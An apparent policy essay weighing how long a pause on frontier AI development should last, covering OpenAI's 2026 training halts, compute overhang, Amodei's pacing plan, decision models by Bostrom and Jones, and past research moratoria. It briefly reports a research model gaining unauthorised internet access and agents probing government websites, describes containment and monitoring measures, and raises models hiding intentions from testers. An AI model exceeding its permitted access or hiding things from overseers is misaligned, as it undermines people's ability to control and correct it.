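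Two years would let researchers try a training method, test whether the good behaviour persists in unfamiliar situations, and repeat the process several times. Lindsey's note suggests that this work needs time most. Congress could also pass a law in that time, and an agency could hire people able to enforce it.

The TASTE result is the best reason for a ten-year pause. If AI can run experiments but cannot tell good ideas from bad ones, progress depends on how many people have good judgement, and training them takes years. A student who began a doctorate on the first day of the pause would finish about halfway through it. But if researchers mainly lack advanced models to study, they would learn most of what they can from existing models in the first few years, and the rest of the decade would add little.

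Carlsmith estimates how much progress would justify each extra year. About 0.75% of people die every year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. If a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of waiting is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The threshold is lower for someone who cares more about future generations than about people alive today. He thinks researchers could quite easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades.

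At the demanding end of that range, a ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by ten percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is only 5%. A two-year pause would have to lower it by two points. Carlsmith's calculation shows why someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% could reasonably want pauses of very different lengths. It can't determine how long a pause should be, because nobody can measure the risk to within a point or two.

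### What OpenAI's pauses achieved

OpenAI has tried two short pauses. The first, for two weeks in August 2026, covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on models that the company intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, during and around that pause, the company isolated its research environments more strictly and stopped models there from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let that work resume one piece at a time. It also extended a monitoring system that inspects what a model is doing with each fragment of text it produces. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI's largest planned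 run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

None of this prevented another failure a month later. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company's agents had also probed government websites in unexpected ways. Work resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now has no live internet connection, its strongest models constantly test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

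The September pause showed that a leading company can stop its most advanced training, make definite improvements to security and start again within eleven days, which rebuts the claim that stopping is impossible. It is much weaker evidence for a pause imposed by law, because OpenAI chose when to stop and when to restart, and its rivals did not have to stop. It also provides very little evidence about alignment, which was unlikely to change in eleven days. OpenAI reported in November that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces.

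OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a better template for a law. During the September pause, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The halt applied to a single model and depended more on the test result than on a date.

### Can safety researchers manage with the models they have?

Nora Belrose objected in the 2023 debate that a pause would cut alignment researchers off from the advanced models they need. According to Astral Codex Ten, she argued that people who theorised about dangerous AI before interesting systems existed, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Alexander thought researchers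 do benefit from advanced models, which is why he took the surgical pause more seriously than the simple one.

The objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023. A pause on training would leave researchers with the models that already exist, and Amodei, who once shared Belrose's doubt, now calls those models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The automated researchers achieved their results on small open models, which almost any pause would still allow. Researchers will presumably run out of things to learn from existing models at some point, but nobody seems to be close to that.

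Belrose also predicted that governments would restrict safety research in case it made AI more capable. OpenAI's experience in August supports a mild version of this prediction. The company prioritized safety and alignment when moving work to its newly secured environments, so some of that work had probably been waiting too.

Carlsmith would deal with the problem by writing an exception into the halt. He thinks the halt should mainly make room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, and he criticises proposals that only forbid things and leave the rest for later. But techniques for training a well-behaved model can overlap with techniques for training a more capable one. An exception broad enough to be useful would allow some laboratory to advance the frontier, while a strict one would bring back Belrose's complaint.

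Pausing later, as in the surgical version, could give researchers better models to study, but those models might also be harder to monitor. According to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that companies may need to slow down as AI takes over more research and monitoring becomes less reliable. If a pause is delayed until the most informative models exist, those models might already have learned to hide things from the people studying them.

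### Overhang

Companies would keep making progress during a pause. If a law forbade only large training runs, they could keep buying chips and finding better methods, then use everything at once when the pause ended.

A rough calculation shows how big this overhang could be. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose that a company's own stock of chips grows at the same rate, that training methods become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and that the company uses the same share of its chips for its first run after the pause as for its last run before it. The effective compute available for a run, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, then grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year, or 15 × 15 = 225-fold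 in two years.

| What stops during the halt | Growth in effective compute after six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 3.9 times | 225 times |
| Large runs and research on better methods | 1.6 times | About 6 times |
| Large runs, research and chip growth | None | None |

Over ten years, the first case gives more than 500-billion-fold growth, which mainly shows that these rates could not last a decade.

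Without a pause, effective compute would have grown by the same 225 times over the two years, so the overhang does not put companies ahead of where they would otherwise have been. But the pause removes the steps in between. A company that trained a new frontier model every six months would have taken four steps of about fourfold each and could have tested each model, whereas after the pause it could make the whole increase in one run. Whether that is worse than not pausing depends on how much safety researchers learned during the pause.

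A regulator could restore the steps by easing the limit gradually. If it let effective compute rise fourfold every three months, companies would need about a year to work through the 225-fold increase. But a compute threshold measures only operations, and better methods account for a factor of 36 (6 × 6) in that increase. A company whose first run after the pause used no more operations than its last run before it would therefore still make a 36-fold jump in effective compute. To prevent that jump, the regulator would have to restart companies on runs about a thirty-sixth as large, and few legislators would consider that an end to the pause.

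The usual reply to the overhang argument is that a halt would also cut investment in chips, because companies buy many of them to train larger models. It would probably slow research as well. If chip stocks grew 1.5-fold and efficiency twofold each year, the two-year figure would fall from 225 to 9.

This reply is partly right, but companies would still need chips to run existing models for their customers, and they could move those chips to training on the day the pause ended. The reply is weakest for a pause with a known end date, because companies would know when to have their chips ready. Stopping chip growth would remove the overhang in the calculation, but it would also affect everyone who uses AI chips for harmless purposes.

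### Amodei's plan to slow down

Companies could also gain time by slowing down without stopping. This would avoid most of the overhang because they would keep training and testing models. Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier" is one such plan. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and a drastic speedup in AI progress since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mostly to AI helping to build its successors.

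His September essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

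The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in agreeing that the pace should slow, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the outside evaluators and said a handful of organisations must not control AI. The investor David Sacks was among those who questioned Amodei's motives. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

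Amodei became more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He now wants a law with five parts, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
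- Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

The last part is close to a conditional halt, although Amodei writes in the same essay that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His version would stop individual companies at specific levels of ability, not the whole industry at once. He prefers levels of ability to caps on compute, which weaken as methods improve. But he gives no values for these levels, and somebody would have to measure them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

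Anthropic's voluntary version is much weaker than the law Amodei recommends. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research on making later models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly small, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he compares Amodei to someone who drives at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offers to slow down to 85.

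Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that the dangerous stretch of self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. The 14-day waits that Amodei's company has committed to would then add up to 84 days. The 60- to 90-day waits in his proposed law would add up to between 12 and 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" he asks for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases if companies kept using older models for research while they waited.

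Other critics doubt that any voluntary scheme can work. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to banking supervisors, but the media scholar David Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that banks listen to supervisors because the government can penalize them severely. Amodei seems to have accepted much of this by November, when he asked for binding rules. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him that a federal law should leave states free to go further, but objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company which sets a good example by staying in front also makes everyone else race to catch up. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

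### Agreeing to a shorter halt

Amodei's supporters show that business leaders will accept a small demand more readily than a large one. In June, two senior figures at Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Quartz, 2026). More than 1,300 employees have signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI down. Far fewer people in the industry have endorsed the Sanders-Casar ban.

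These proposals also differ in what they would stop, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of an end date. Ordinary signatories don't seem to need one, since the 2025 statement set no date and has attracted more than four times as many names as the 2023 letter. The statement had a narrower target and appeared when more people were worried about AI, but its success makes it hard to argue that the public will only support a halt that ends soon. Governments and companies have more to lose, so an end date probably matters more to them.

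Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law might also prevent the companies from agreeing among themselves to pause. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin safety work, but safety work is easier to defend in court than a joint decision to stop making a better product. A pause ordered by Congress would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law.

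No authority above governments can order them to pause, so they would have to want to. Carlsmith thinks this is less hopeless than people assume, and gives an example with two countries. In it, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other country does. If neither rushes, the chance eventually falls to 10%. When the other country is racing, your country does better to race too, because winning lowers the risk and puts your country in charge if people survive. When the other country holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few governments would accept that increase in order to lead.

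Each country therefore does best by copying the other, so the situation is stable whether both race or both wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that does not believe in the danger will race regardless, in which case his more hopeful picture does not apply.

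A short pause is a smaller commitment for a government, but his example also shows that it gives the government less reason to comply. Racing adds 40 points of risk only because waiting brings the risk down to 10%. If a two-year pause brought it down only to 45%, racing would add five points, and a government might well decide that leading the world was worth the extra risk.

### Keeping the choice open

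Some people want to be able to stop AI development without yet deciding to do so. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, for example, that the United States should prepare now through "low-regret" measures, meaning ones that would have few downsides if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Carlsmith similarly wants governments to develop the ability to slow or stop AI development before they know how much they will need to use it, and both positions are compatible with never pausing.

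The argument for a time-limited pause is that people will know more when it ends. Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. Opponents of a pause were optimistic about alignment, and most of the pessimists seemed open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If he was right, a two-year pause followed by a fresh decision makes sense, because two years of research should change at least some people's minds.

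Belrose instead predicted that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research. An alignment result would do little to persuade people whose objections are religious or economic, or a company that had spent two years buying chips.

An expiry date also makes it easier to end the pause than to extend it, because a minority of senators could block an extension whatever the evidence showed. Congress could reduce the problem by keeping the pause in force until both houses had voted on whether to renew it. But senators who wanted the pause to continue could then prevent the vote, and the pause would no longer end on a set date.

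Carlsmith is wary of a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He would rather have standards that apply at each new level of AI ability, with a decision each time about whether to continue. He also warns against setting those standards too high. Some campaigners want formal proof of safety, or near-unanimous agreement among scientists, before development resumes, but the world stays exposed to other dangers while it waits. Carlsmith would have decision-makers ask whether another year of waiting would lower the total risk, which they could answer only if someone had been measuring what the previous year achieved.

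## What delay costs and what waiting is worth

About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might be able to prevent many such deaths. A pause could therefore mean lives lost, even if nothing goes wrong while it lasts. But it would also give researchers time to make the technology less dangerous, and governments time to learn how dangerous it is before they commit themselves.

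In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, published papers on why it can be better to learn more before making an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher considered a government choosing whether to develop wild land. If it waits, it can still build later, but if it builds, it cannot get the wilderness back. Even when building looks slightly better on present evidence, the government may do better to wait, because waiting keeps both choices open while it learns more. Economists call this benefit option value. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) cites a similar result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, that when some of the harm from a technology such as AI is irreversible, it can be best to adopt it later.

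Waiting can be valuable even if research done in the meantime does not make superintelligence any safer, because a government can learn more about the risk before deciding whether to build. Suppose that a good outcome with superintelligence is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a world that never builds it S, which for now is 0.80. Researchers think the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 38%, so their overall estimate is 20%. Building now is then worth 0.80, the same as never building. Suppose also that five years of research would show which figure is right, and that each year of delay reduces the value of a good outcome by 1%. If the figure is 2%, the government builds and gets 0.98 × 0.99^5, or about 0.93. If it is 38%, the government does not build and keeps 0.80. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.87 on average, more than building now or never building.

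The gain from waiting disappears if what the government learns could not change its decision. With S at 0.50, it would build even at a 38% risk, so it would lose about 5% by waiting five years and gain nothing.

### Is never building it irreversible too?

Human extinction caused by a superintelligence would be irreversible, but Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that refusing to build one would also bring irreversible losses. Playing on the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die of something. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

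This is true of each person who dies, but much less true of the policy. A government that declines to build superintelligence this year can build it next year, just as the government in Arrow and Fisher's example can still develop its land. More people die with each year of delay, which is why the example above subtracts 1% a year and does not treat refusal as a disaster. That 1% is slightly more than the sum of Carlsmith's yearly death rate and yearly chance of another catastrophe. Never building superintelligence would be irreversible for humanity as a whole only if something stopped later generations from changing their minds, and a law that Congress can repeal does not stop them.

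### Building now, pausing or never building

Now suppose that a five-year pause cuts the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 10%. Building now is worth 0.80. Pausing and then building is worth 0.90 × 0.99^5, or about 0.86, so a permanent ban is the best option only if S exceeds about 0.86. The table shows results for different levels of risk. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Risk now | Risk after five years | Build now | Pause, then build | A permanent ban wins if S exceeds |
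|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ban is easily the best option if the risk is very high and research barely lowers it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about present methods. At a moderate risk, it is the best option only if one thinks a world without superintelligence would be nearly as good as a world with safe superintelligence. The pause is worse than building now when the risk is already small or when nobody uses the time well.

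A longer pause adds little. If the risk halved again to 5% over a second five years, the value would rise only from 0.856 to 0.859, and a third five years would lower it to 0.84.

The table slightly undervalues the pause because it gives no value to the ordinary lives people lead during those five years. If those years are valued at S, the pause that halves a 20% risk is worth about 0.86 + 0.05 × S, and the ban is better only if S exceeds 0.90.

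### What the models imply about S

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his simpler model, they can switch on an AI that makes them richer by a fraction g each year but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. They should run it until v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. In the US, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, they should run the AI until v(c) reaches 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which v(c) already exceeds, so they should never switch it on.

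In Jones's model, how long people should run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money stops improving their lives. With γ at 1, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk of extinction. Jones says his values for δ, the yearly risk of extinction, are "completely made up", so the contrast between the two cases matters more than either figure.

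In Jones's second model, people either adopt AI permanently, facing the whole risk at once, or never adopt it. They should adopt it if the risk is below δ* = 1 − S, where S is the ratio of total well-being without AI (U0) to total well-being if AI goes well (U_AI). Bostrom makes the same comparison in years of life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could give them about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it at a risk x then increases average remaining life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below 97%.

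| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never | S |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, γ just above 1 | 35% | 0.65 |
| Jones: the same growth, γ = 2 | 5% | 0.95 |
| Jones: the same growth, γ = 2, death rate halved | 29% | 0.71 |
| Bostrom: 60 years of life left instead of 40 | 33% | 0.67 |
| Bostrom: 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% | 0.03 |
| Bostrom: 1,400 years, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 0.56 |

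Only the second row has an S high enough for a permanent ban to beat a pause that halves a 20% risk. Jones found that even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk in that row only from about 5% to 7%, because with γ at 2 there is a ceiling on how much money can improve a life. That ceiling does not apply to the benefit of living longer. So the case for a permanent ban is fairly good if superintelligence would mainly make people richer, but weak if it would also let them live much longer.

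Nobody knows whether superintelligence would deliver cures for ageing and disease. Delaying it would forgo only the benefits that nothing else could provide, and narrower AI, which Hendrycks's proposed pause would exempt, might deliver some of the cures first. Bostrom accepts the implication, writing that if people became confident that ageing would kill far fewer of them within five years even without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for it, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

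### How long to wait

Jones does not model a pause, though he says it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, Houlden (2024) added a six-month pause to Jones's simpler model and assumed it would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause usually left people slightly worse off because it postponed growth from AI. It helped only when γ was low and either the pause cut the risk to 0.9% or people gave more weight to the future. With a higher γ, people would run the AI so briefly that making it safer gained them little.

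Bostrom derives the launch date that gives people the longest average life. The risk from launching is p0 today and falls at a rate r as researchers make progress. People die at a yearly rate of m0 before the launch and m1 after it. The best date is t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)], or today if the result is negative. For a 20% risk that halves every five years, the formula gives a wait of about two years.

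That answer depends heavily on m0, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because people have about 40 years left. But most people die late in those 40 years. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population each year, and with that rate the formula gives a wait of ten and a half years. The best wait on his assumptions is probably a little shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still several times longer than two years.

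His fuller model has a similar weakness. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a nearly ready system, because they can study it directly. He assumes that the risk then falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, at 25% a year for another year, at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that. In most of his scenarios the best pause lasts 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, exactly when he assumes progress slows. His advice to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before using it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") therefore comes largely from the schedule he chose. The schedule is plausible and close to the idea behind the surgical pause, but researchers could find that most of the progress comes earlier or later.

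*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models a planner who can run safety tests, which riskier systems fail more often. The planner launches after enough good results and keeps waiting after bad ones, rather than picking a date in advance. This improved the outcome in all eight scenarios, though only by 0.06% to 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumed rather weak tests. The average wait rose from 3.9 years to about 5 in one scenario and fell from 6.3 years to 4.2 in another, where the average risk at launch rose slightly. Being able to respond to test results has option value, which favours a conditional halt over both a fixed date and a ban that ignores new evidence.

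Under Bostrom's formula, never building advanced AI is best only in extreme cases, such as a 99% risk that research cannot reduce. If people discount future years at 3%, never building is also best at a 50% risk that research cannot reduce.

### The danger of standing still

People might also destroy civilisation in some other way during a long halt. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use δ for the yearly chance that people cause a catastrophe which ends civilisation. The chance of avoiding one forever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of δ over all future years. X is finite only if δ eventually falls towards zero. If technology stopped while some danger remained, δ would never fall, and a catastrophe would be certain sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growth to help, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. The danger would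 first rise and then fall. It would fall fast enough to give civilisation a chance of lasting if γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, is above 1.

With a yearly danger of 0.1% today, their example gives a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that by only 0.7 percentage points, so a short delay adds little risk. Five years at a standstill would add about half a percentage point, while the hypothetical pause cuts the risk from AI by ten points. Even an 80-year halt, which Yudkowsky and Soares suggest might be enough, would add only about 8%. If the danger stayed at 0.1% a year, catastrophe would eventually be certain, but civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years.

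A ban on superintelligence would stop one technology, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together. They write that holding back dangerous tools while promoting vaccines may do more good. They treat separately the case in which the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it, which is the main fear about superintelligence. In that case, postponing a dangerous experiment leaves its risk unchanged unless people use the time to make it safer, while never running it removes the risk. In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". That is a good argument against halting technology in general, but it does not settle whether to ban superintelligence.

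### People alive now and people not yet born

The models disagree about S partly because they count different people. Bostrom's paper considers only people now alive, though he stresses that an overall judgement would have to include other factors. In a reply to readers that appears to be his, he declines to argue that this is the right approach. By his reasoning, people who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence sooner than others, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay.

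Some people who could gain from haste reject this argument. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. An older person may also refuse to gamble with a grandchild's life. Bostrom answers that younger people love their parents and grandparents too, so these concerns might roughly cancel out. But the grandchild might lose nearly all of a normal life, while the grandparent has already had most of one.

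Someone who thinks that about 70 years makes a full life would put S much higher than Bostrom does. He replies that old people disagree, citing a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows how much these patients valued the time they had left, but not that they would risk everyone's life for centuries more. Bostrom grants that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

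Concern for future generations can favor either more caution or less. In *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. When Jones gives the distant future almost full weight, with γ at 2 and infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because his model adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live and, with births unchanged, longer lives make the population grow faster forever. Anyone who does not think a larger population is better in itself can ignore the 91% figure.

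A government can act on the risk from AI without settling how much weight to give future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on future generations alone, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of his scenarios, even without counting future people. That spending would make a pause more useful, since a pause is worth little if nobody lowers the risk during it.

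### Would a permanent ban be a catastrophe too?

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential catastrophe as the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, and counts permanent stagnation as one. If people could never cure ageing, settle other planets or protect themselves from natural disasters without superintelligence, a ban that lasted forever would forfeit nearly all of that potential. S would then be close to 0, and almost any risk would eventually be worth taking.

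The word "eventually" matters because, on this view, a century's delay would lose almost nothing compared with millions of years of future civilisation. Someone who agrees with Bostrom about stagnation should fear a ban that nobody can ever lift, but could support a very long halt if it made superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly this position.

A ban on superintelligence might not cause stagnation, since scientists could still use narrower AI. People might still cure ageing or reach other planets without superintelligence, but more slowly. Some people also deny that unused potential is a loss, because nobody would exist to miss it. Others, including Aguirre, object to superintelligence even if it is obedient. If they think a world without it would be better than the best world with it, S is above 1 for them, and a permanent ban is the better choice however small the risk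 becomes. They would then have no reason to want the law to include an end date or a condition for lifting the ban.

The stagnation objection is strongest against a worldwide ban with strict enforcement. Bostrom points out that such a regime would leave nowhere for development to continue, so no country could correct another's mistake. He also describes how a halt could become permanent without anyone choosing it. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each generation may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the next may do the same for the same reasons.

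## Whether past moratoria on research and technology ended when they were meant to

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 debate that a pause on AI could become indefinite quickly, rather than over generations. He put the chance at 10% to 50% that open-ended legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by at least ten years compared with an unregulated market. He saw three ways this could happen. Legislators could pass an indefinite ban at the start, as many have for human cloning. They could pass a temporary halt and extend it, as Germany did with nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that nobody can build anything, which Barnett thinks roughly describes American nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990.

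Barnett expected an AI pause to last because nobody can prove that a new system is safe, and a model might hide its intentions from the people testing it. The overhang would also grow each year, so ending the pause would look increasingly dangerous. People who feared for their jobs would also have reason to keep it.

He also thought that a pause of several decades would probably need a world government, because training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, and any country that broke ranks could become enormously rich. He compared the problem to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate even though the reward for being one is far smaller. His two worries are hard to reconcile, since a halt that needs a global police state to keep it going is unlikely to drag on through inertia. But one country can keep its own halt for decades while the rest of the world carries on, and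 most of the cases people cite are national.

Barnett lists several moratoria that governments or scientists soon lifted and others that became lasting bans. He counts the 1958 halt on nuclear tests among the lasting ones, but it collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, two years before a treaty banned most tests.

### Two halts that ended

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. The letter covered two types of experiment, according to *Trust in Science*, which compares that episode with later calls to ban the editing of human embryos. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself.

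The halt had no fixed end date but was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards. That conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter, and most participants voted to resume under strict rules. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, met straight after the conference and recommended using the conference's conclusions as guidelines. The full guidelines followed in July 1976.

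According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, these guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of laboratory security and a type of weakened bacterium. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could amend the rules, and it loosened them within a few years as experience showed that the dangers were small. Some researchers had resented the precautions from the beginning. At a 1973 meeting, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned that the precautions would cost grants and delay the control of cancer.

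Even so, the National Library of Medicine describes the halt as "universally observed". It probably helped that almost nobody was making money from the technology yet. Stanford applied for a patent during the halt, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened in 1976. A year later a team in San Francisco, racing others to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results, but the episode suggests that compliance was already getting harder.

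The American pause on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily, also ended as planned. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS until it had a policy for reviewing this work. It adopted one in December 2017 and resumed funding. Researchers who depended on federal grants had little choice but to comply, but the government could only ask others to stop.

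In May 2025 President Trump suspended funding again and gave his science office 120 days to write a new policy, but the policy took more than fourteen months. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replaces the earlier rules, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International* (2026). Institutions that break it can lose federal funding for up to five years. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) lists seven prohibited categories, including the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

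This is now a prohibition with no end date, although a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress. Its vagueness also resembles Barnett's third route. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told the site that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. So the first pause ended as its terms provided, and a broader one followed less than eight years later.

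### Two halts that outlasted their dates

Germany's nuclear moratorium was meant to last three months. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent extension of the country's reactor lifetimes and ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down. An eighth was already offline. The government appointed an ethics commission, which recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and at the end of June parliament voted 513 to 79 to do so. The eight reactors never restarted. The other nine were due to close by the end of 2022, but the last three stayed open until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

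The operators obeyed the order and then went to court. RWE won a ruling that the original three-month order against its Biblis plant had been unlawful, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for the wider phase-out, but neither the ruling nor the payment brought a reactor back into operation.

Germany's nuclear moratorium after Fukushima is Barnett's clearest example, but it is not quite a case of a temporary measure lasting simply because it was in place. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's coalition had weakened that law only months before Fukushima. The moratorium mostly returned the country to its earlier policy, and it could have ended in June 2011 if a majority had wanted it to.

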